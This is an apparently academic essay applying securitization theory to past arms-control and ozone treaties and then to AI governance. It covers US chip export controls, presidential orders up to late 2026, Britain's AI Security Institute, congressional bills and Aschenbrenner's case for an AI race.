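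Nixon renounced germ weapons on 25 November 1969. In public he cited the danger to humanity, warning that the weapons might "produce global epidemics and impair the health of future generations". The government's internal review had focused on their military drawbacks. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the side that uses them. According to his speechwriter William Safire, Nixon said privately that the United States would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence, which people campaigning on humanity's behalf wanted to end, thus made it easier to give up germ weapons.

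Countries banned chemical weapons later than biological weapons, even though gas had killed about 90,000 soldiers in the First World War. Both superpowers thought gas might be useful on a battlefield. Nixon kept the American stocks, and countries did not sign a full ban until 1993. The difference suggests that military usefulness mattered more than the strength of the warnings.

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, and to destroy any they have. In the preamble, they say they are acting "for the sake of all mankind". The Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating may complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. Baruch had refused such an arrangement for the atomic bomb, but Nixon's officials could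 accept it for biological weapons because they had already decided to give these up whatever other countries did.

The Soviet Union signed the Convention and then greatly expanded its programme. From about 1974 it hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug maker. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on weapons made from anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth only in 1992. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States that year, said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Inspections might have exposed the Soviet programme and corrected that belief.

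Sears included the Biological Weapons Convention in his study of failure, though he put the word "failure" in brackets when introducing his three main cases. By his standard, there is a strong case for calling the Convention a failure, because the largest germ weapons programme in history grew in one of the countries that had drafted it, while it was in force. Half a century after the ban took effect, Paxton and Yassif were still looking for ways to dissuade governments from developing and using such weapons in *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*.

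Those who call the Biological Weapons Convention a partial success point out that more than 180 countries have joined and that no government openly claims a right to germ weapons, whereas nuclear powers parade their missiles. The United States had destroyed its stocks by 1973. A government that wants germ weapons now has to hide them, which makes it harder to train troops to use them or to threaten anyone with them. From 1995 to 2001, countries negotiated a draft agreement to add inspections. The United States then rejected it, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets.

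### Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 helped keep the number down. Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, it has inspectors, who work for the International Atomic Energy Agency and check that members without nuclear weapons are not diverting material to make them.

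The interests of the great powers explain the treaty's terms better than its appeal to all mankind does. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about most things in 1967, yet they put forward identical drafts. Both would keep their weapons, and both wanted fewer rivals. The Soviet Union especially wanted to keep the bomb from West Germany. Many American allies could safely sign because the United States had promised to defend them, and other countries signed partly because their neighbours did. Fear probably helped, since the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had frightened both superpowers, but the binding limits they drafted applied to other countries.

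In *Securing our Survival (SOS)*, Dalaqua (2011) examined a later campaign to turn the nuclear powers' promise to negotiate about disarmament into a convention abolishing nuclear weapons. The campaigners presented nuclear weapons as an urgent threat to humankind and abolition as the way out. Dalaqua found that this made them prominent in debates among governments but did not win them the convention. No nuclear-armed country has joined the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Appeals to humanity's survival accompanied both that treaty and the earlier one, but the nuclear powers accepted only the earlier one, which let them keep their weapons.

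### The ozone layer

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and harms crops. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which manufacturers used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy some of the ozone. In May 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal hole in the layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They later agreed to phase the chemicals out completely. Every member of the United Nations has joined the treaty, and UN scientists expect the layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040.

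The limits on CFCs are the clearest success among the cases, and the great powers limited themselves as well as others. The usual explanation is that doing so cost them little. DuPont, the American company that was the world's largest producer of CFCs, came to support international limits in 1986 and stood to profit from selling replacements. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that avoiding skin cancer deaths was worth far more to Americans than giving up CFCs would cost, even if other countries did little.

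But the cost was low partly because of the rules. DuPont had cut back its research on CFC substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed it when limits looked probable. The Protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined, which made staying out expensive. From 1990, richer members paid poorer ones to switch to substitutes, and China and India then joined.

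Compliance with the ban on CFCs was easier to check than compliance with the ban on germ weapons, because scientists can measure CFCs in the air. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions fell soon afterwards.

The debate over the Montreal Protocol was mostly about cancer, crops and cost, and governments did not need to see the ozone hole as a threat to human survival to agree on it. The treaty's preamble refers to "precautionary measures". The negotiations therefore fit risk framing better than securitization, although the image of a hole in the sky made the problem feel urgent to many people. The Reagan administration was divided, and newspapers reported that Interior Secretary Donald Hodel preferred to recommend hats and sunglasses.

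### Orders from the Security Council

A treaty binds only the countries that join it, but the Security Council can bind every UN member, because all members agree in the UN Charter to carry out its decisions. The Council mostly used this power on particular conflicts until 2001, when it began to issue general rules with Resolution 1373 on terrorist financing.

An emergency can bring binding rules into force quickly. Governments had written a treaty against financing terrorism in 1999, but by September 2001 only four countries had ratified it. Within weeks of the attacks on the United States, the UN Security Council unanimously imposed several of the treaty's main duties on all states. The attacks surely made the difference, since the treaty had been available for almost two years.

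In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every country to outlaw helping private groups obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to guard the relevant materials and to control their export. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had helped build Pakistan's bomb, had recently confessed to selling nuclear technology abroad, and American officials feared that terrorists might be among the next buyers. The Council later extended the oversight committee's mandate until 2032.

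In both resolutions the Council acted for international peace and security, not to protect humanity in the sense that Bohr or Baruch meant. Its claim was therefore closer to what Buzan and Wæver call existing order universalism. Terrorists were also a convenient enemy, because every government could agree to restrain them without giving up a weapon of its own.

Some states complained that the method lacked legitimacy. During the debate on Resolution 1540, Pakistan, then a member of the Council, questioned whether fifteen states could make laws for the rest when five of them kept nuclear weapons. India said it would not accept obligations from treaties it had not signed. Pakistan still voted for the resolution after the sponsors made clear that it would not override existing treaties.

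Human rights groups had a different objection to Resolution 1373, which did not define terrorism. Each government could use its own definition, and some passed laws broad enough to use against political opponents. Jeremy Greenstock, the British diplomat who first chaired the committee overseeing the resolution, said in 2002 that monitoring human rights was outside its task. The Council gave human rights more attention only after many of the laws were in force. Compliance is also uneven, because a government can pass a law and report it to the committee without having the customs officers to enforce it.

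### The cases side by side

| Case | Who gave the warning | What was to be protected | What states agreed | Did it hold? | Did the framing do the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy, 1942–46 | Scientists, then the US government | Humanity and the United States | A commission, but no limits | There was nothing to keep | It started the talks but could not finish them |
| Biological weapons, 1968–75 | Scientists, Britain, Nixon | Mankind in public, US security in private | A complete ban without inspectors | The US complied; the Soviet Union cheated | Low military value mattered more |
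| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Both superpowers and many other states | Mankind and the superpowers' position | No new nuclear powers; talks on disarmament | Mostly, for states without the bomb | It helped, alongside great-power interest |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Scientists | Human health and the ozone layer | Cuts in CFCs, later a phase-out | Yes, with some cheating | Mainly risk framing, helped by low costs |
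| Resolutions 1373 and 1540 | The US and the Security Council | Peace and security | Duties on all states to act against terrorists | Unevenly | Yes for 1373; probably for 1540 |

The five cases in the table cannot separate the effect of a warning from the effects of cost, military usefulness and great-power interest, because all of these varied along with the framing. The cases are also not independent, since the same few governments dominated all of them and the memory of one negotiation shaped the next. And they are famous cases, so a list of dangers that nobody ever negotiated over might look quite different. They still disprove the claim that warnings of a danger to humanity always end in a race, since states have sometimes accepted binding limits after such warnings. They also disprove the claim that a frightening, well-founded warning is enough, since the atomic talks failed despite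 vivid warnings from people with great authority. In none of these cases did a great power give up a weapon it still considered vital because it was persuaded that humanity was in danger. That is a reason for caution, but there have been too few attempts to show that it is impossible.

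## Has AI been securitized?

Governments have securitized AI only in part. The United States treats China's access to advanced AI chips as a threat to national security and has restricted valuable chip exports to prevent it. Many of the scientists and executives who develop AI have asked the world to treat the technology itself as a danger to humanity, but no government has yet taken extraordinary measures for that reason.

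How people describe AI in speeches and official texts doesn't always match what governments are prepared to do about it through laws and orders. President Biden used a wartime law to regulate AI in an order that mostly described it in terms of risk. President Trump has talked of threats and dominance while leaving the main decisions to the companies.

### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI on 30 May 2023. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had done as much as anyone to develop modern AI, and the heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Unlike Carl Sagan, who warned of nuclear winter as an outsider, some of them were selling the technology they warned about. Their role in building AI gave them standing as experts, but their commercial interest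 led critics to suspect them of advertising the power of their systems or seeking rules that smaller competitors could not afford to follow.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the statement as a threat-based attempt at humanity securitization. The statement names extinction as the danger, presents the matter as urgent, and lists AI alongside nuclear war, for which governments have made exceptional arrangements.

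The classification is reasonable, but the statement is only part of a securitizing argument, because it contains a threat but no point of no return or way out. The omission was deliberate. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told the *New York Times* that a long list of proposed measures would have diluted the message. The statement also describes the goal as mitigating a risk, and it also compares that risk to pandemics, which health agencies mostly prepare for with surveillance and stocks of medicine. Someone could have signed it wanting either a worldwide ban or a larger research budget.

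An open letter published two months earlier by the Future of Life Institute, another American non-profit, did propose a way out. It called on AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if developers would not. The letter attracted tens of thousands of signatures and a great deal of press coverage, but it did not persuade the part of its audience that could act. No leading developer announced a pause, and no government imposed one.

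Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells read the statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety differently, as risk framing on a world scale. At these meetings, held in Oxford, Beijing and Venice in 2023 and 2024, scientists from China and the West discussed how to prevent disasters caused by AI. They too wanted to protect humanity, and they used the word "catastrophic" in a way that the study did not find in American government documents. But in Beijing the scientists expected technical research and "a prudent international governance regime" to deal with most of the danger.

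### How American officials write about AI

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells collected 25 American texts from government bodies, scientific and technical experts, and the press (CNN and the *New York Times*). They tagged passages with thirty codes, such as "threat", "adversary" and "regulation". They took the first codes from securitization theory and added others after an initial reading, then counted how often each code occurred and which ones occurred together.

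The sharpest contrast is between a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to advise it and the president, and Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023. The commission wrote about a rival that the United States had to outdo, whereas Biden's officials wrote about hazards that agencies had to manage. "Militarization" made up 10.67% of the codings in the commission's report and 1.60% of those in the order, while "regulation" made up 3.34% and 20.32% respectively. The researchers also counted 696 references to China in the commission's report. In the order, "risk" alone accounted for 42.24% of the codings.

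The researchers suggest two explanations. One is that organizations write according to their purpose, so a national security commission writes about threats, while a White House that has to coordinate many departments writes about risks. The other is party politics, since most of the threat-based texts came from Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's. They consider the party explanation unproven because an order Trump signed in December 2020 was worded more in terms of risk. The explanation based on purpose also fits the rest of their evidence better. "Militarization" accounted for 43.7% of the codings in a 2020 report on AI and national security by the Congressional Research Service, which works for members of both parties.

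The researchers searched government websites for documents that discussed AI together with national security, technological risk or emerging threats, so these figures can show how security talk varies, but not how common it is. Only two of the texts treated AI as an ordinary political matter, and a search of the agriculture and education departments' websites would surely have found more. An order that instructs regulators is also bound to mention regulation more often than a report on military competition. The dialogue statements are an odd fit for a study of American discourse, since Chinese scientists signed them.

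The texts also predate Trump's second term, when the language of rivalry moved into the president's own orders. His order of November 2025, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission*, set up a programme to use AI in scientific research and described America as "in a race for global technology dominance". The next month he signed an order that opened by linking American leadership in AI to "national and economic security and dominance across many domains" (Federal Register, 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*). Its main purpose was to discourage states from regulating AI. Security language thus supported an argument for fewer rules, since anything that slowed American companies could be seen as helping China.

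### Does "safety" mean the same thing everywhere?

The American texts do not show how other governments see AI. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) compared official documents from the European Union, the United States and China from 2023 to 2025 to find out why governments that all speak of "AI safety" regulate it so differently.

Their method was to measure which words occur near one another. A computer moves a window of 15 words along the text, one word at a time, and records which terms appear in it together. For two terms *x* and *y*, let P(*x*) and P(*y*) be the shares of windows that contain each of them, and P(*x*,*y*) the share that contain both. The strength of the link is

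log₂[P(*x*,*y*) / (P(*x*)P(*y*))] ÷ −log₂P(*x*,*y*)

If the terms were unrelated, P(*x*,*y*) would equal P(*x*)P(*y*) and the result would be zero. If they appeared only together, it would be one.

| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term closest to "safety" | Health (0.517) | Robustness (0.383) | Stability (0.242) |
| Second closest | Security (0.319) | Reliability (0.342) | Evaluation (0.226) |
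| Mentions of "safety" | 154 | 26 | 196 |

Guo and Zhang conclude that each government is regulating a different object. The EU treats AI as a product, like a toy or a medical device, that must be safe for its users before it can go on sale. American officials treat safety as an engineering matter, so a safe system is one that works reliably under stress. Chinese officials are concerned with what AI services might do to social order. The most influential terms in each set of documents, meaning those linked to other well-connected terms, follow the same pattern. In the EU they concern certification, in the United States fields such as education and employment, and in China the content that AI generates and how companies label it.

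The Chinese column poses a translation problem because the word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". English speakers can distinguish a safe bridge, which will not fall down, from a secure one, which has guards against saboteurs. A translator of "AI *anquan*" has to choose between the two words, and the choice can make the same official sound concerned about technical failures or about hostile actors. Chinese speakers can make the distinction by adding other words, but counting how often Chinese documents mention "security" does not show whether the writers see AI as a threat.

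The evidence for the three meanings is uneven. Because the window moves one word at a time, a term that occurs once falls into 15 windows. "Robustness" and "reliability" each fall into 15 windows in the American documents, so each apparently occurs once. The claim that Americans understand safety as engineering therefore rests on two words, although other terms in the American list, such as "risk mitigation", suggest a similar meaning. "Stability" falls into 135 windows in the Chinese documents, or about nine mentions. The evidence is much stronger for the European documents, which mention "health" more than eighty times, partly because the EU's AI Act repeatedly lists health, safety and fundamental rights together.

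Guo and Zhang also assume that all three governments have securitized AI, and ask only what happened next. Much of what they describe looks more like ordinary administration, such as European officials checking technical files and American officials considering bias in hiring. Different meanings also don't rule out an agreement. Countries with very different legal systems cut their use of CFCs because they could name the chemicals, and an AI agreement could similarly name a measurable quantity, such as the computing power used to train a model.

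### Chips for China

The most drastic measure came on 7 October 2022, seven months before the extinction statement, when the US Department of Commerce restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. The rules covered many chips made abroad with American technology, and Americans needed a licence to help certain Chinese factories. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough. In some technologies, he said, the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

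The department said that China was using advanced computing to modernize its armed forces, including its nuclear weapons, and to monitor its own citizens. The referent object was therefore the United States and its allies, and the threat was a rival state. People could support the controls without believing that AI could endanger humanity.

The controls were legal under American law. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department restrict exports for national security reasons and skip the usual public comment period. The controls are harder to reconcile with world trade rules, which generally forbid export limits but make an exception for essential security interests. China complained to the World Trade Organization in December 2022, and the United States replied that the organization should not judge questions of national security. That reply comes close to textbook securitization.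 A defender could answer that the exception is itself one of the rules, and that the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc for four decades. But those restrictions applied to a Cold War opponent, while China was one of the American chip industry's largest customers.

Other governments were also an audience. Chinese factories might have bought machines from Dutch and Japanese companies instead, so the controls would have been less effective without help from the Dutch and Japanese governments. Both governments introduced their own restrictions in 2023, though neither named China as the target.

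In his last week in office, Biden tried to extend the controls to most of the world. The Trump administration withdrew that rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. Officials who thought these sales endangered the country's survival would be unlikely to have accepted a share of the revenue. The administration still barred sales of Nvidia's newest chips to China, and supporters of the deal argued that it would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. That is also a security argument, but it allows for bargaining. Chip exports had moved partly back into ordinary politics.

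### Biden's order of 2023

Biden signed his order on AI on 30 October 2023, five months after the extinction statement. He based its strongest provision on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president direct industry for national defence. It required companies to tell the government if they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which was more than any known model had used. They also had to report how they protected the model from theft and what their safety tests had found. The threshold was lower for models trained mainly on biological data.

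Biden's reporting requirement was less drastic than the name of the Defense Production Act suggests. In March 2020 Trump used the Act to order General Motors to make ventilators for coronavirus patients. Biden used a milder power in the Act, under which the Department of Commerce had for years sent compulsory questionnaires to defence suppliers. No company had to delay a model, change it or ask permission to release it. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that drug and aircraft makers routinely have to report in this way, and think the requirement fits within normal politics.

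Critics, many of them Republicans, objected that Biden was stretching a defence law to regulate commercial software without asking Congress. They had a point about procedure, because Congress had never debated whether AI developers should have to report, but the duty itself was mild. The order was therefore a borderline case by the test of exceptional measures. Another provision relied on a standing national emergency over foreign cyberattacks, which President Obama had declared in 2015. This provision directed the department to propose rules requiring American cloud computing companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. Officials proposed the rules but had not finished them when Biden left office.

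Trump cancelled the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He did not need Congress's consent because Biden had issued the order without it.

### From safety to security in Britain

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government had set up the institute in 2023 to test advanced models for dangerous abilities. Kyle announced the change during the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political leaders and military officials. The institute would focus on issues such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on criminal uses of AI.

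Dropping "safety" from the institute's name was an ordinary administrative decision. The institute could not block a model before or after the change, and developers still gave it access voluntarily. Some observers suspected that ministers mainly wanted to please the new American administration, which associated "safety" with unwelcome regulation. The institute's American counterpart also dropped the word in June 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

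The new name may still affect the institute's work. Paris School scholars would look at which officials it now meets, whose problems it studies and how it recruits. Closer ties with police and intelligence agencies could make fraud and terrorism seem more important than accidents. However, the institute has continued to study whether AI systems could escape human control, which is much closer to the extinction warning than to ordinary crime. Kyle's change from "safety" to "security" would not show in Chinese, which uses *anquan* for both.

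### Thirty days for the government

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order on frontier models, the most capable AI systems available. In *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, Cameron (2026) describes the order as a break with the administration's hands-off approach. She traces an earlier proposal partly to Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company considered too dangerous to release to the public. The administration stressed continuity. Its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (The White House, 2026), celebrated the removal of Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies".

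The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives some support to both descriptions. Trump wrote that advanced AI makes the country stronger but raises "new national security considerations". He directed officials to develop a secret test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), a defence department agency that intercepts foreign communications, decides which models are capable enough to be covered. Companies may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to share it with other "trusted partners", such as operators of important infrastructure, whom the companies and the government choose together. This period ends before public release, although news reports often described it as the 30 days before release.

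Participation is voluntary, and the order contains no penalty for refusing. Under one clause, nothing in that section authorizes a compulsory system of licences or permits for new models. *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (Washington Technology, 2026) treats this clause as a prohibition on licensing. Read literally, the clause only withholds the authority to create such a system, which Congress could still create by law.

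The companies strongly influenced the final order. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) says that Trump was due to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders. Washington Technology reports that an earlier outline would have given the government 90 days instead of 30. It is unclear how much the calls achieved. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) notes that the signed text is nearly identical to a draft that leaked on 22 May, so the main concessions may have come before the postponement. Either way, officials who believed that the country's survival was at stake would probably not have let industry cut the government's inspection time by two-thirds.

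The order broke no normal rule. Its binding parts apply to the government itself, whose departments had to strengthen their computer defences within weeks. The German news site heise online doubts that the rest is voluntary, and describes the companies as "voluntold" in *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. A company that hopes for government contracts may find it hard to refuse the NSA, but governments often put this kind of pressure on large firms.

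Officials' work did change, however. An intelligence agency now sets the threshold for oversight in secret, whereas Biden published his. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the Congressional Research Service finds that some of the tasks resemble those in Biden's cancelled order. The law firm Skadden thinks the voluntary arrangement could become the basis for stronger federal oversight (Skadden, 2026, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*). If so, security officials would already be running it when it became compulsory.

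The order protects the nation and its computer systems. It does not mention humanity, extinction or the possibility of people losing control of AI.

### "Super intelligence"

Trump's order of 29 September 2026 replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the federal government's official communications. Trump objected that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Mills (2026) reports in *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"* that existing laws and contracts keep the old term.

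Researchers had long used "superintelligence" for AI that would outthink the best human minds in nearly every field, and those who warn of extinction use it for what they fear most. In *Trump's Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'* (Talking Points Memo, 2026), Jason Blazakis observes that the word suggests abundance to some and doomsday to others. Trump used it to describe a technology the United States should be proud to lead. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), described the order as an attempt to rebrand the technology while others were calling for limits on it.

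The renaming was therefore closer to the opposite of a securitizing move, at least for the technology. Trump used harsher language about people. In a social media post that Blazakis quotes, he called those who would not adopt the new term "THE ENEMY!" The order applies only to federal agencies and led to no measures against these people. A president can normally decide what federal agencies call things, so the order was odd but within his ordinary powers.

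Another part of the order may have more lasting effects. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a legal definition of "super intelligence", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. According to Mills, the proposal also had to address whether the new definition should replace the existing legal definition of AI. If Congress adopted a narrower definition, some systems might fall outside rules that now cover them.

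The same day, the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord. They promised to monitor their most advanced models, submit their procedures to outside assessment, and have their boards oversee dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Vice President JD Vance said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Biden had obtained similar voluntary promises from seven companies in July 2023. The accord addresses risks through self-regulation, which is further from emergency politics than an ordinary law would be.

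### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had drafted much stronger measures. The news site Transformer compared three of them that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator within the Department of Commerce that could stop the release of a dangerous model, but none had become law.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the most limited of these bills, because it contains no binding national safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, the kind of requirement that Trump's June order declined to authorize. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would station government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to others. It would also let the government limit how quickly the abilities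 of AI systems grow.

Requiring approval before release, as in Schiff's bill, can be ordinary regulation, as it was for American drugs. In 1937 a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed about a hundred Americans, many of them children. The next year Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. Lawmakers were reacting to a scandal, but they did not treat the drug industry as a threat to the nation's survival or suspend anyone's rights. This is evidence against Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's view that AI would probably have to be securitized before governments could register, monitor and control all AI above a certain level.

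A limit on how fast a technology improves is harder to compare with anything in consumer law. Regulators normally reject particular products without limiting how fast an industry advances. Of the measures in the three proposals, this limit comes closest to an extraordinary measure. Yet most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, a strange delay in an emergency, and its sponsors are seeking the limit through the usual legislative process. The bill had one Republican supporter at the time of Transformer's comparison, so its sponsors had not yet persuaded the audience whose votes they would need.

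### The verdict, country by country

Whether AI counts as securitized depends on the country, the referent object and which of the three tests of success one applies.

| | Did the audience agree? | Did exceptional measures follow? | Did officials change what they do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, protecting itself from China | Yes, in both parties | Yes, on chips, with later exceptions | Yes |
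| United States, protecting humanity | Some of the public, but not Congress | No | Slightly |
| Britain | Nobody has really asked | No | Yes, to some extent |
| European Union | It accepted an argument about risk | No | Yes, through ordinary law |
| China | Hard to tell | Hard to separate from normal controls | Yes |

The strongest example of AI being securitized is American policy toward China. The Biden administration introduced the chip controls, the Trump administration kept most of them, and allied governments adopted their own. But this policy has securitized the trade in chips more than AI as a whole. American companies can develop and sell AI at home with little interference, and the Trump administration treats their success as part of the country's defence.

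The warning about extinction has done much less well in Washington. Most American voters in the 2023 poll endorsed the statement, but moral support is different from a vote in Congress. Even the June order would count as successful securitization under Floyd's looser test of changed behaviour. But the threat it cites is cyberattack on American systems, so it would be a mistake to count the order as a success for those who warned about human extinction.

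In Britain the evidence is mainly a new name, a new team and a published list of priorities. Outsiders can't easily tell how far the institute's daily work has changed, because it tests many models under confidential agreements with the companies. The same problem exists in the United States, where the NSA's test is secret and the public doesn't know which models it covers.

The European Union has done the most to regulate AI through ordinary lawmaking. Its AI Act, which came into force in August 2024 after more than three years of debate, bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and places duties on the makers of high-risk systems and of the largest general-purpose models. The Act gives legal force to the framing of AI as a risk. But it does not apply to AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it reveals little about how European armies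 and intelligence services regard the technology.

China is the hardest case. Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. In the United States, the same requirements would break with long-standing free speech rules. Chinese officials have reviewed books, films and websites for decades, so these controls extend the country's normal politics to a new product.

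The political scientist Jinghan Zeng argued in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021) that the central government was presenting AI as a security matter to mobilize local governments, companies and the public behind its plans. This fits Vuori's finding that dictatorships have audiences too. But Zeng wrote before ChatGPT's release, and Guo and Zhang's later evidence consists of official documents that use one word for protection against both accidents and enemies. Without records of what Chinese leaders say to one another, nobody can be sure whether accidents or enemies worry them more.

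## Does the security framing hand AI to the military and feed a race?

Some critics of security language about AI are more afraid that governments will accept the warning and draw the wrong conclusion than that they will ignore it. Officials who see AI as a matter of survival may treat it as a weapon and worry mainly about who gets it first, in which case a warning that scientists meant to slow the technology down would speed it up.

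The argument has five steps:

1. A government comes to believe that AI is a matter of survival.
2. Armed forces and intelligence agencies take charge, because survival is their business.
3. These agencies specialize in hostile states, so they concentrate on the rival's AI and pay less attention to the dangers of their own.
4. Slowing down starts to look like surrender, and safety rules look like help for the enemy.
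5. The rival notices, becomes frightened and speeds up too, which seems to confirm the original fear.

Five steps can each be plausible and still be unlikely to all happen. If each had an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones had, all five would happen only about a third of the time. But a country can also take later steps without taking the earlier ones. The United States restricted chip exports because it feared China, without first accepting that AI might endanger humanity.

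### Aschenbrenner's case for winning

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in 2024. He expected AI to match human experts by about 2027, take over AI research and soon far surpass people. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*, he argued that the free world's survival would depend on who built such AI first.

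Aschenbrenner's model was the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. The two sides had forces of similar size, so he attributed the result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He thought that AI could do decades of military research in a year or two, which would make a short lead equally decisive. The leading country might even find and destroy its rival's nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers before the rival could use them.

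The chapter has the three parts of a securitizing argument. The threat is a dictatorship with superintelligence. The point of no return is near, because Chinese spies might steal the most important ideas from American companies within one or two years. The way out is for the United States and its allies to protect their secrets and build a lead of perhaps two years.

Aschenbrenner also feared the technology itself. He wrote that developers might have to stop for six months at some critical moment to make sure they could control their systems, and that only a country well ahead could do so without losing its lead. He called an international safety treaty "fanciful" because any government that took AI seriously enough to fear an accident would also see that a few months' delay might leave it behind forever. When the superpowers cut their arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads,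 so neither could gain much by cheating. A country that cheated with a secret AI programme might gain a decisive advantage. He therefore wanted the United States to win first and then offer China a deal, with a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs.

In the next chapter, *IV. The Project*, he predicted that the security services would be in charge by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He presented this as a forecast more than a recommendation. In December 2026 the companies are still separate and competing, and they give the government only voluntary previews of their models. There is still time for his forecast to come true, but the government would have to take far more control than it has now.

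A critic who applied Sears's theory to the essay that summer called it a clear case of national securitization. The critic counted 31 uses of "national security" and six of "humanity", and found that the essay nearly always presented China as the enemy. Aschenbrenner's forecast could also be self-fulfilling, since officials who believe that a race is inevitable have a reason to start racing. Word counts are crude evidence, and these don't reflect how much Aschenbrenner wrote about humanity destroying itself. But he treated that danger as a further reason for the nation to stay ahead, whereas Sears treats protecting humanity and protecting the nation as competing aims.

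The critic's most serious objection is that leaders would have to convince themselves and their country that survival depended on staying ahead, and then choose to give up part of their lead for safety. The atomic bomb project is a discouraging precedent. It began out of fear of a German bomb. By the end of 1944, American investigators in Europe had learned that Germany was nowhere near having one, yet the project continued, and only one of its scientists, Joseph Rotblat, left for that reason.

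There might not be a lead to give up, either. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one, the philosopher Toby Ord points out that Soviet spies got past the security of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. He expects rival AI programmes to stay close behind in the same way, which would leave little time for safety work at the end.

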